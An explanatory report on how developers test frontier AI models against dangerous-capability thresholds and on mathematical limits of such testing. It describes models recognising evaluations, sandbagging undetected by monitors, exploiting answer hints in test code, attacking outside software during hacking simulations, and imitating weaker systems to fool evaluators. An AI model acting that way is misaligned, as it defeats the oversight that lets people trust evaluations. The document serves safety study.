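METR could advise on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the developer decides whether to release a model and has to rely on whatever test results it has by then. Anthropic and OpenAI both published rules in 2023 for making that decision from test results. They now apply those rules to models that pass most of the tests the rules relied on.

### Tests at fixed steps of computing power

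Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Under the policy, if a model showed certain dangerous abilities, Anthropic would not deploy it or train more powerful models until the matching safeguards were in place.

To catch an ability in time, Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. A technique that gets the same result from half the computing power counts as a doubling. The tests also had to give a warning well before a model reached the threshold. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic: Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* tentatively reads this as putting the warning, or "yellow line",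 at least six times lower in effective compute than the threshold, or "red line".

Suppose a model would reach the threshold at effective compute T, and the tests start to give a warning at T/6. If a model with effective compute c triggers no warning, c must be below T/6. The next test comes at 4c, which is below two thirds of T. Anthropic would therefore get its warning before the threshold, with a factor of 1.5 to spare.

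The calculation assumes that the tests bring out everything the model can do. AISI cites a range of improvements from better elicitation, equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 5 to 20. If the tests missed an improvement at the low end, a model that triggered no warning could already be at 5T/6, and only 20% more effective compute would take it to the threshold. At the high end, the model could already be at more than three times T when tested.

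It also assumes that dangerous abilities grow smoothly with effective compute, so that a model at T/6 shows recognisable early signs. The OLMo-2 checkpoints cast doubt on this, because a little more training of a different kind raised the programming score achievable through training with rewards from zero to around 20%. Someone also has to decide what an early sign looks like for an ability that no model has yet shown. In the 2023 policy, Anthropic admitted that it would be "building the airplane while flying it".

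To rule a capability out under version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, Anthropic had to show that researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. The tests had to include versions of the model without safety training, because that training might hide an ability. Anthropic also had to forecast whether further training and elicitation would change the results before the next round of tests. In this report's notation, it had to estimate C(B) for an attacker's budget B and allow for growth in B.

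Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. Anthropic described it as a comprehensive rewrite, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of its list of updates. The policy is built around a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which covers planned safety work, and Risk Reports, with rules for external review. It also weakened the 2023 commitment to pause, which no longer holds if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the same structure. A Risk Report can take into account safeguards and the model's behaviour as well as its abilities, so a developer can argue that the risk is low without relying entirely on a capability ceiling.

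### Claude Opus 4 and the benefit of the doubt

The first hard case under the older policy came in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the policy required stronger safeguards both when a model reached a threshold and when Anthropic had not determined that it was sufficiently far below one. The second condition applied to Opus 4. The threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop them.

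The decision drew on three kinds of evidence, according to a summary of the biological and chemical part of the *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025). Automated tests covered virology problems, knowledge of biological weapons, and ways around companies' screening of DNA orders. In expert red-teaming, specialists tried to get dangerous help from the model and judged what they got. Anthropic also ran uplift trials, which compared how well people with and without the model could work out how to acquire a biological weapon.

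An uplift trial comes closest to measuring what the threshold describes, which is what a person can do with the model. But it is slow, needs many participants for a precise result, and can underestimate the model's capability if the participants use it badly. Automated tests are quick and repeatable, but someone has to judge how well a score on virology questions predicts the outcome of a real attempt. When the three kinds of evidence left the answer open, as they did for Opus 4, the 2025 policy called for the more cautious choice.

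Anthropic could do this without delaying the release because it had prepared the safeguards beforehand. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company started the work after Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need the safeguards, because it expected a later model to come closer to the threshold. Anthropic still had to rule out the next threshold, since ASL-3 safeguards would not have been enough for a model that reached ASL-4.

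By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests for one of the higher thresholds, according to its system card. The tests could "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy" (quoted in gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice*, 2026). The high scores did not prove that Opus 4.6 had reached that level, because the tests were easier than the work the threshold describes. But such tests can help rule out a capability only while the model fails them, so Anthropic had to rely on other evidence and on judgement.

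### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level for hacking

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

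Before it had a firmer finding, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's network and tool access, and began monitoring all agentic use of the model, including in training. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI assigned Astra the Critical level in *Path to Astra* (2026). It also limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the new safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

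The evidence for the Critical level came from demonstrations as well as scores. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had memorized some of the flaws from its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded with a different one it recalled from 2024. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. During that test, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

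In the most telling tests, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. They supervised it but offered no ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and it adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

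One such success is enough to show that Astra can do this to that browser. Concluding from a browser and an operating system that it can do the same to "many" critical systems still takes judgement, and an outside tester's results were more mixed. Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited these failures if it had been arguing that Astra was below Critical, but they would not have disproved the successes its own experts had watched.

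### Four tests for a biological ceiling

In the same card, OpenAI concludes that Astra has not reached the Critical level in biology, a conclusion that had to rest on Astra's failures at tasks. A model reaches that level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI assumes that such a model would have to get past several bottlenecks, including the design of new biological parts. It tests for that ability with four prediction tasks that are not dangerous in themselves.

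| Test | What the model predicts | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus shells | How well altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy package their contents | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Human protein | How single changes affect the protein SHP2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Cell entry | Which bat coronaviruses can enter cells through which mammals' receptors | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Co-evolution | Which mutations will appear next in a virus of bacteria and in the DNA it lives alongside | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

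OpenAI concludes from the four scores that Astra does not need Critical safeguards for biology. The scores are measurements, but the rest of the argument is mostly expert judgement. Experts decided that design is a bottleneck and that these tasks represent it. OpenAI says three of the thresholds are difficult to set, and it based them partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It set the fourth, for virus shells, with guidance from experts inside and outside the company. It describes all four thresholds as preliminary and expects to change them.

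A proxy of this kind supports a ceiling only if a model that could design a dangerous pathogen would also do well on the proxy. OpenAI argues that the human protein task meets this condition because it is more constrained than open-ended design, and a model that does badly on it is probably not ready for the harder problem. This is reasonable, but a designer doesn't have to predict every result correctly. An expert working with a model might generate many candidates and test them in experiments, in which case moderately accurate predictions could be enough.

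Astra also scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on two of the tests, with 0.528 against 0.529 for the virus shells and 0.45 against 0.43 for cell entry. But SecureBio's results in the same card suggest that Astra's ability in biological design had improved more than these scores indicate. The two versions of Astra that SecureBio examined were the first models it had tested to generate designable proteins within its limits on time and computing. A designable protein is far from a pathogen, but generating one is a success at design, and OpenAI's four tests measure prediction.

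An older test that OpenAI was retiring shows how a low score can mislead. The model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Each question had exactly one correct answer, but the model was not told this. Picking one candidate at random would be right 20% of the time, yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and Astra 0.0%. Scores below chance probably reflect how many candidates the models chose as well as what they knew about proteins. OpenAI also found that some earlier checkpoints had worked out the number of correct answers from a variable whose name contained "single_true".

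OpenAI handles refusals more rigorously by counting every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had tried. This raises Astra's score on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge from 63% to 90%, above the experts' 80%. Astra passed the thresholds on three of the four tests for the High level, and OpenAI treats it as High in biology as a precaution. The correction does not account for questions that Astra tried and got wrong but might have got right with a better prompt.

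The card calls its evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities" and lists further prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs and other scaffolds as ways to get more capability. OpenAI therefore claims only that its scores are far enough below the thresholds, not that they are a ceiling. That claim is easier to accept for cell entry, where Astra scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75, than for the virus shells, where the gap is 0.072. A simple public model scores 0.288 on the virus-shell test, so Astra's score is about three quarters of the way from there to the threshold.

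OpenAI also placed Astra below the High level for AI Self-Improvement. Astra found the cause of 32 of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days, which the company says is under its indicative threshold. It adds that speeding up the training of a tiny language model does not demonstrate the ability to run training at full scale. That is true, but such a small test cannot rule out the ability either.

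### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

In September, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of the company's two chemical and biological thresholds, which concerns known weapons. It treated the higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns new weapons that could do far more damage, as not reached.

In a card from three months earlier, in June, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still judged that it had not crossed CB-2. The two statements are compatible because of how Anthropic defines the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that version 3.3 of the policy changed the relevant description from a model that significantly helps threat actors to one that can "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise", meaning the expertise of world-leading specialists.

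Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews most major system cards, objects that the narrower definition is strictly harder to meet and so weakens the policy. He also doubts the new wording's assumption that scarce expertise is the only bottleneck. The narrower definition may be easier to test, since evaluators can compare a model's work with a specialist's. But under it, a model may give attackers a good deal of help and remain below the threshold, so "CB-2 not reached" does not mean that the model is useless for developing new weapons.

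Anthropic has based other negative findings on comparisons with other models. *System Card: Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview. *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026) says that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. METR used the same reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI used it for gpt-oss.

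Comparison saves work, and it is sound if the newer model is weaker in every respect that matters. But a model that is weaker "overall" may still be better at one dangerous task, and any mistake in the first model's assessment carries over to the second's. The LessWrong post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* notes that Anthropic wrote no new Risk Report for Opus 4.8 because of the comparison, and argues more generally that the card's reassurances sometimes go beyond its evidence. The method is of little use for a model such as Claude Fable 5.1, which does advance the frontier, according to Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026).

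### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model may notice that a company's files look invented, or that a puzzle resembles a published benchmark. If the model then behaves differently, the test no longer measures what it would do in normal use. Researchers usually detect this recognition by reading the model's written reasoning, so their figures miss any that the model does not write down.

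OpenAI replayed about 54,000 tasks from its own staff to see how Astra would have handled them. The model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests by Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI systems, the figure for Astra was 41% at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo had only three days for testing, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

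OpenAI suggests treating a test in which the model reasons about its graders much like one whose questions appeared in its training data. It also checked whether awareness of being tested explained its own results. In the replayed tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned being tested, the reduction was about 57%. This is some reassurance, but the check cannot account for awareness that neither model expressed.

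Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report that Opus 4.6 can often tell tests from real use even when it does not say so. When Anthropic suppressed this recognition inside the model, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common. The LessWrong version of *Claude Opus 4.8* says Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 voiced awareness of being tested more often than its recent models did, although one of Anthropic's test tools gave the opposite result.

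Most of this evidence concerns what a model chooses to do rather than the limit of what it can do. A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines a capability test only if the model then holds back. OpenAI reports that Astra could underperform when told to, without its monitors reliably noticing. Nobody has shown that Astra did this unprompted in the biology tests, and its high scores elsewhere are evidence against it generally hiding its abilities.

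The two kinds of evidence depend on each other, however. Once a developer can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, it leans more on evidence that the model is unlikely to use it. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 argues this way, and one of its main claims is the model's "inability to undermine the alignment assessment". Tests of the model's intentions are trustworthy only if the model lacks the skill to undermine them. The report supports this claim partly with the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, so its argument about intentions still depends on an argument about inability.

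### Outside review and the European code

Several outside groups, including Irregular, SecureBio, Apollo and AISI, tested Astra before its release and found things that OpenAI's own tests had not. AISI placed the model in simulated hacking contests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and the model attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When AISI explicitly banned internet access, the model did so in 2 of 500 runs. AISI was unsure how much the result depended on the model's suspicion that the scenario wasn't real.

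These groups tested Astra but did not decide whether it had reached a threshold. OpenAI's internal advisory group made a recommendation, and its leadership decided. When testers have only short access, their failure to find something is also weaker evidence that it is absent. AISI could not finish testing how well monitors would work on Astra as an agent, and it makes no claim about that. To verify a capability ceiling, outsiders would need enough time to try methods that the developer had not thought of.

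The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets the most detailed public standard for ruling a capability out. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed. For the most capable models, the code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art. Evaluators must minimise the risk that they draw out too little of the model's capability or that the model deceives them, including by sandbagging. They must also match the elicitation that misusers could realistically achieve, and use scaffolds and tools like those expected in practice.

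The code thus calls for a search at a stated attacker's budget, much like version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy. It does not require proof that the search found the maximum, and the "state of the art" changes as methods improve, so a test that was adequate last year may fall short this year. The code also calls for independent external evaluation unless a developer can show that a model is as safe as one already assessed, so European rules allow the argument by comparison too.

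### Precaution in place of a ceiling

Developers can answer much of the criticism of their tests by saying that they do not need a verified ceiling. If a model might be dangerous, they can apply safeguards and release it. The safeguards are worth applying whenever pH is greater than K, where p is the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, H is the harm the safeguards would prevent if it does, and K is their cost. If K is one hundredth of H, a 2% chance is enough, so a developer could be fairly confident that the model is harmless and still be right to apply them.

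When a developer cannot rule a capability out, it can take precautions as if the model had it. Anthropic did this with Opus 4, and OpenAI did it with Astra in August and again in biology. This approach works well because the uncertainty that makes a ceiling hard to establish becomes a reason for caution. It also removes most of the incentive to test badly, since weak elicitation makes release easier under a rule that requires proof of danger but should not help under one that requires proof of safety.

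But the precaution covers only one threshold at a time. OpenAI relied on the four prediction tests to conclude that Astra did not need Critical safeguards for biology, so it applied High ones. Whenever a developer applies one level's safeguards as a precaution, it makes a new claim that the model can't reach the next level, as Anthropic did with Opus 5.5. That claim is harder to test because the higher thresholds describe work that few people can do and nobody can safely rehearse.

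A developer that relies on safeguards also has to argue that no attacker within a given budget can get past them, which is again a claim about methods that nobody has tried yet. Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's set of prompts designed to extract forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompts it did not refuse would still have to get past classifiers and account monitoring, but a persistent attacker can try many prompts. A developer that controls access can at least watch for such attempts, block the account and repair the weakness, whereas it gets no such warning of a model's undiscovered abilities until someone brings them out.

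## What mathematics can prove about a model's limits

A developer who relies on tests to show a model's limits has to allow for methods that nobody has tried. A proof can cover those methods too, because it is based on how the model is built rather than how it has behaved. Computer scientists have proved upper bounds for transformers, the networks behind most language models, but the quantities they bound differ considerably from the abilities that safety policies describe.

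### What a model can compute in one pass

A transformer is a stack of layers. To produce a token, it runs the text so far through the stack once, and each layer processes the output of the layer below. A longer prompt gives each layer more to process but adds no layers, so the number of sequential steps for each token stays fixed.

Suppose someone mixes up five cups with a long series of swaps and asks for their final order. Each swap acts on the result of the one before, so the obvious method takes one step per swap. A model that has to answer immediately must do all of this computation within its layers.

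In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal build on their earlier proof that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A problem belongs to TC⁰ if circuits of one fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the length. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote over any number of inputs. Tracking the cups is probably outside TC⁰, but this depends on the widely believed, unproven conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class whose circuits may get slightly deeper as the input grows.

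The limit loosens when the model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes input to the first layer, so the model can write down the order of the cups after every swap and do one easy step per pass. The table shows how the limit changes with the number of written steps for an input of length n.

| Steps written before the answer | What transformers can solve |
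|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at most, and probably still not whether a route connects two points in a one-way network |
| Proportional to n | The cup problem and everything else that needs only a fixed number of memory states, but nothing that needs memory growing faster than n |
| A power of n | Exactly the class P, the problems a computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of n |

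The upper limits apply to models whose numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. Merrill and Sabharwal used an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard design to prove what transformers can do with written steps. They proved that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

TC⁰ is a ceiling for a model limited to one pass, whatever its weights, so fine-tuning cannot raise it. But few users are limited to one pass. When there is no limit on how much a model can write, the theory rules out very little that matters for safety, because P includes most of what people use computers for. The remaining practical question is how many tokens someone will pay for.

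### Where a particular model starts to fail

The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length and doesn't give the length at which a given model will fail. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for that length in small transformers. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit of reasonable size can reach. In their main task, the model is given a list of rearrangements of five objects, with each rearrangement drawn from a set of 60, and has to name the single rearrangement that results from applying them in order. If the conjecture about TC⁰ is true, the ceiling for long lists is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 1 in 60, or about 1.7%.

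In experiments by He and colleagues, models that wrote down each intermediate result were right every time on lists of up to 128 items. Replacing the written steps with filler reduced accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models trained to answer without writing any steps could follow about the first eight items with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight. A model with many more layers might therefore handle lists longer than anyone would give it, even though the theorem guarantees that it fails on long enough lists.

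He and colleagues conclude that their results match the theory exactly. But some of the failures have another cause. On a related problem that a shallow circuit can solve completely, the four-layer models without written steps reached only 25% on the longest lists, because training had not found the solution. Larger open-weight models from the Qwen3 family, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, scored at most 3% without their written steps, even on lists of four items. They did equally badly on two problems whose ceiling is 100%. The theorem cannot explain those failures, so it may not explain the failures on the main task either. The main-task results are consistent with the proved ceiling but do not show that the models reached it.

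### Reasoning without written steps

A limit on unwritten reasoning is useful for oversight even if it does not limit the model's final ability. Developers monitor models partly by reading their chains of thought, and this works better if a model cannot do much complicated reasoning without writing it down.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose measuring a model's opaque serial depth by breaking its computation into simple operations, most of which take two numbers, and counting the operations on the longest path that does not pass through something a person can read. Adding 4,096 numbers has a depth of 12, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, reaching the total after 12 rounds (2¹² = 4,096).

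Finding the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as a network is probably intractable. But any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, which is the kind of bound a ceiling requires. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind calculated upper bounds ranging from 4,490 for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 11,662 for the largest.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, refine the measure and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

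depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model), S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the number of layers doubles this figure, while doubling the width adds only about 5%.

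According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open-source model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000. Models that use latent reasoning could go far beyond that. They feed their internal values back into themselves without turning them into words, so the depths of successive passes add up. After 1,000 such passes, the model in the example would have a depth of almost five million. A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before producing a token, falls between text-based and latent reasoning.

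The result depends heavily on which text counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that drafts a whole block of text and revises it repeatedly. The model's depth bound is 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma model if the drafts are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable. Sheffield and colleagues count any text as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human material, even if later training has garbled it. With this definition, a developer can calculate the depth before training begins, but a model with a low depth can still write text that nobody understands. Cryptographic results also limit what inspecting the text can rule out, since a transformer could in principle hide computation in text that looks ordinary.

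Outsiders need to know the model's design to calculate the bound. For GPT-6 Astra, they have only a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models.

### How much a model can store

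Storage capacity is a simpler kind of ceiling. If a model has a billion parameters of 16 bits each, its weights can hold at most 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes, of arbitrary content. This limit follows from counting the possible settings of the weights, so it holds for any training method.

Training seems to use only part of that space. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. Some of the training data was random, with no pattern to learn, so a model could predict it better than chance only by memorising it. As the data sets grew, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 450 megabytes for a model with a billion parameters.

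Unlike the 2 gigabytes, this figure is an empirical estimate that varies with the setup. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, obtained with artificial facts. That estimate requires the model to see each fact 1,000 times in training, and according to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), it drops to 1 bit with 100 exposures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for another family of transformers trained on random labels. At that rate, the same billion parameters would hold only about 100 megabytes. Each estimate comes from one training method, so it is a lower bound on how much a model can store, and a better method might store more.

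Even a firm storage limit would rule out only certain claims about memory. A trillion tokens of training text, at roughly four bytes each, take up 4 terabytes, almost 9,000 times the 450 megabytes. Text doesn't compress nearly that much, so the model cannot have memorised all of it word for word. But it could easily have memorised any particular document, since ten pages of laboratory instructions take up only a few tens of kilobytes.

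The limit also has little bearing on skill, because a short rule for multiplication gives the right answer to any number of problems, while a table of all the answers would need unlimited space. The limit doesn't restrict what a model can look up with a web browser either.

### Proofs over a set of inputs

Formal verification is the attempt to prove that a specific trained network has a certain property for every input in a stated set. For an image classifier, the property might be that small changes to a given picture's pixel brightness never change its label. A proof covers every altered picture in the set, not just the million that a test might try.

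A very small network shows how this works. Its input x can be any number from 0 to 1. Its one hidden unit computes r = max(0, x − 0.5), which is zero until x passes 0.5. The output is y = x − r. The task is to prove that y never exceeds 0.5.

A quick method bounds each quantity separately. Since x is at most 1 and r is at least 0, y is at most 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method ignores that r is large whenever x is. An exact method splits the problem into two cases. If x is at most 0.5, then r is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 0.5. If x is larger, then y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. These cases cover every possible input, so they prove the property.

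Each hidden unit that could be on or off doubles the number of cases, so 50 such units produce about 10¹⁵. Verification software can skip many of these cases, but the general problem is NP-complete for networks of this type, so every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case. A language model with 60 layers and a width of 4,096 typically has about a million comparable units for each token. Faster approximate methods are still practical at that size, but their errors build up from layer to layer, and the resulting bounds may rule out almost nothing.

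Proving that a model "cannot help with a dangerous task" requires turning that phrase into a precise condition on inputs and outputs, a problem that more computing power would not solve. Whether a text helps depends on what its reader already knows and whether the instructions in it work, and neither is a property of the network. A person could also spread a request over many conversations, each harmless in itself.

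A verifier could prove narrower statements, for example that a model never produces any of 1,000 listed sentences, but the model could still produce paraphrases of them. The verifier could instead try to prove that the model never writes anything a certain classifier would flag as harmful. Such a proof would not rule out harmful text that the classifier misses. If the model can also use tools, the proof has to include a description of how those tools behave.

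### Rice's theorem and networks of fixed size

In the early 1950s, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that for any non-trivial property of what programs compute, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. People sometimes cite this theorem as evidence that no one can ever verify what an AI system will do.

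The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever finishes. Alan Turing had shown that no procedure solves it for all programs. Suppose someone had a procedure for detecting programs that print a virus. They could take any program Q and build a new one that runs Q silently and then prints a virus. The new program prints the virus only if Q finishes, so the detector would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

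The undecidability argument applies only to programs that might run forever. A fixed network with a limit on the length of its input and output always finishes, and it has only finitely many possible inputs. In principle, someone could check any precisely stated property by running the network on every input. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, too many for anyone to run.

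The difference matters because a proof can sometimes avoid checking every case, as the two-part argument for the small network did. Rice's theorem does not prevent anyone from proving things about a particular program. The theorem becomes more relevant if a model can write and run programs with unlimited memory, but real computers have finite memory, so even then the practical obstacle is the amount of computation required.

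### What an evaluator can tell apart

The usual argument that tests give only lower bounds on capability is that weak elicitation can miss what a model is able to do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) derives a similar asymmetry from the limits of the evaluator. The paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026, so its conclusions need independent checking, although the main proofs are short.

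Mahran describes each agent, whether a person or a model, by which inputs it can tell apart. Inputs that look the same to an agent belong to the same cell, and the cells together form its partition. The central assumption is that an agent's reply depends only on what the agent perceives of the input, so it must reply the same way to all inputs in a cell. An examinee is at least as sharp as its evaluator if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the evaluator can.

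Two results follow, which Mahran together calls the one-sided bound. An examinee at least as sharp as its evaluator can pass any test the evaluator can grade, provided every question has an acceptable answer. It can also act as if it could distinguish no more than the evaluator can. But an examinee that confuses two inputs must answer both the same way, so if no answer is right for both, it will fail one of them whenever the evaluator tries both. Passing such a test therefore proves a minimum sharpness, but failing it proves a lack of sharpness only if the examinee was trying to pass.

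Mahran's example uses 20 worked solutions to a problem, two for each final answer from 0 to 9, one with valid reasoning and one with flawed reasoning. The evaluator reads only the final answer. It sends an examinee a solution and accepts any reply with the same final answer. One examinee reads both the answer and the reasoning but always replies with a valid solution that has the matching answer. Another cannot judge reasoning but gives the same replies, so the evaluator cannot tell the two apart. A third misreads 8 as 3, so it gives the same reply to solutions with either answer, and the evaluator rejects that reply in one of the two cases.

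A second evaluator who checks the reasoning would let the first examinee prove that it has this skill. But the examinee can hide the skill by answering as before, and it will then fail exactly where the second examinee does. The stricter evaluation can raise the minimum capability that has been proven, but it still cannot show which failures come from a lack of ability.

The most important result for safety is that if a system can tell apart everything a weaker one can, some way of responding would make it behave identically to the weaker system. If it responds that way, no evaluator who sees only behaviour can distinguish the two, however skilled the evaluator is. Mahran concludes that a safety case based only on behavioural tests must assume that the model is cooperating.

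### How far the theory applies to real models

The result about exact imitation is close to a truism, so it matters in practice only if a real system could imitate a weaker model that closely. The system would have to know how the weaker model behaves, at least in the ways the evaluator can observe. Knowing that an evaluator is watching is not enough. Mahran cites an experiment in which models tried to hide their underperformance from a monitor that read their reasoning. The monitor approved only 16% to 36% of the successful attempts to underperform, even when the models knew about it.

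The system must also be able to compute the imitation. Mahran allows any rule that turns perceptions into replies, whether or not the system could carry it out. To copy a weaker language model exactly, a system would have to reproduce that model's particular mistakes on every prompt, which could be harder than doing the task well. If the copy is only approximate, a sharp enough evaluator could find the differences. But finding one would show only that the system is not the model it resembles, and an honest system with unusual weaknesses would also differ from that model.

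Other assumptions make the theory less informative about language models. It deals with which inputs a system can distinguish, and Mahran acknowledges that distinguishing inputs is necessary for competence but not sufficient. A model that can repeat its prompt word for word can distinguish all prompts, even if it understands none of them. Most of a language model's wrong answers are therefore failures of competence, which the result about confused inputs does little to explain.

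The theory also assumes that the system has no memory between questions and always gives the same reply to the same input. If replies are random, a system that confuses two inputs can pass both by luck, with probability at most one in four. Over five independent tries at each input, the probability of passing every time is at most about one in 1,000.

Finding every confusion would require testing every relevant pair of inputs, which is impossible for open-ended work. *LLM Capability Limits*, also a single-author preprint, calculates how large the error from limited testing can be for yes-or-no decisions. After m exact measurements, the worst-case error in reconstructing a system's behaviour is half the share of its work outside the m most common tasks. If the 1,000 most common tasks make up 60% of the work, 1,000 measurements leave a worst-case error of 20 percentage points. This assumes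 that results on one task reveal nothing about another, which is too pessimistic for most real skills.

Evaluators can also avoid some of these limits by using evidence the model does not control. A model that writes both its reasoning and its answer can try to make them agree. A log the model cannot alter provides an independent check, so the model can hide only what the log does not record.

Changing the model can also get around the result about imitation, which applies only to a fixed system. Fine-tuning recovered skills that researchers had planted and hidden. Adding random noise to the weights can also expose underperformance. Mahran describes an experiment in which researchers did this to models they had instructed to do badly. Scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the skill.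 An evaluator needs access to the weights to try this.
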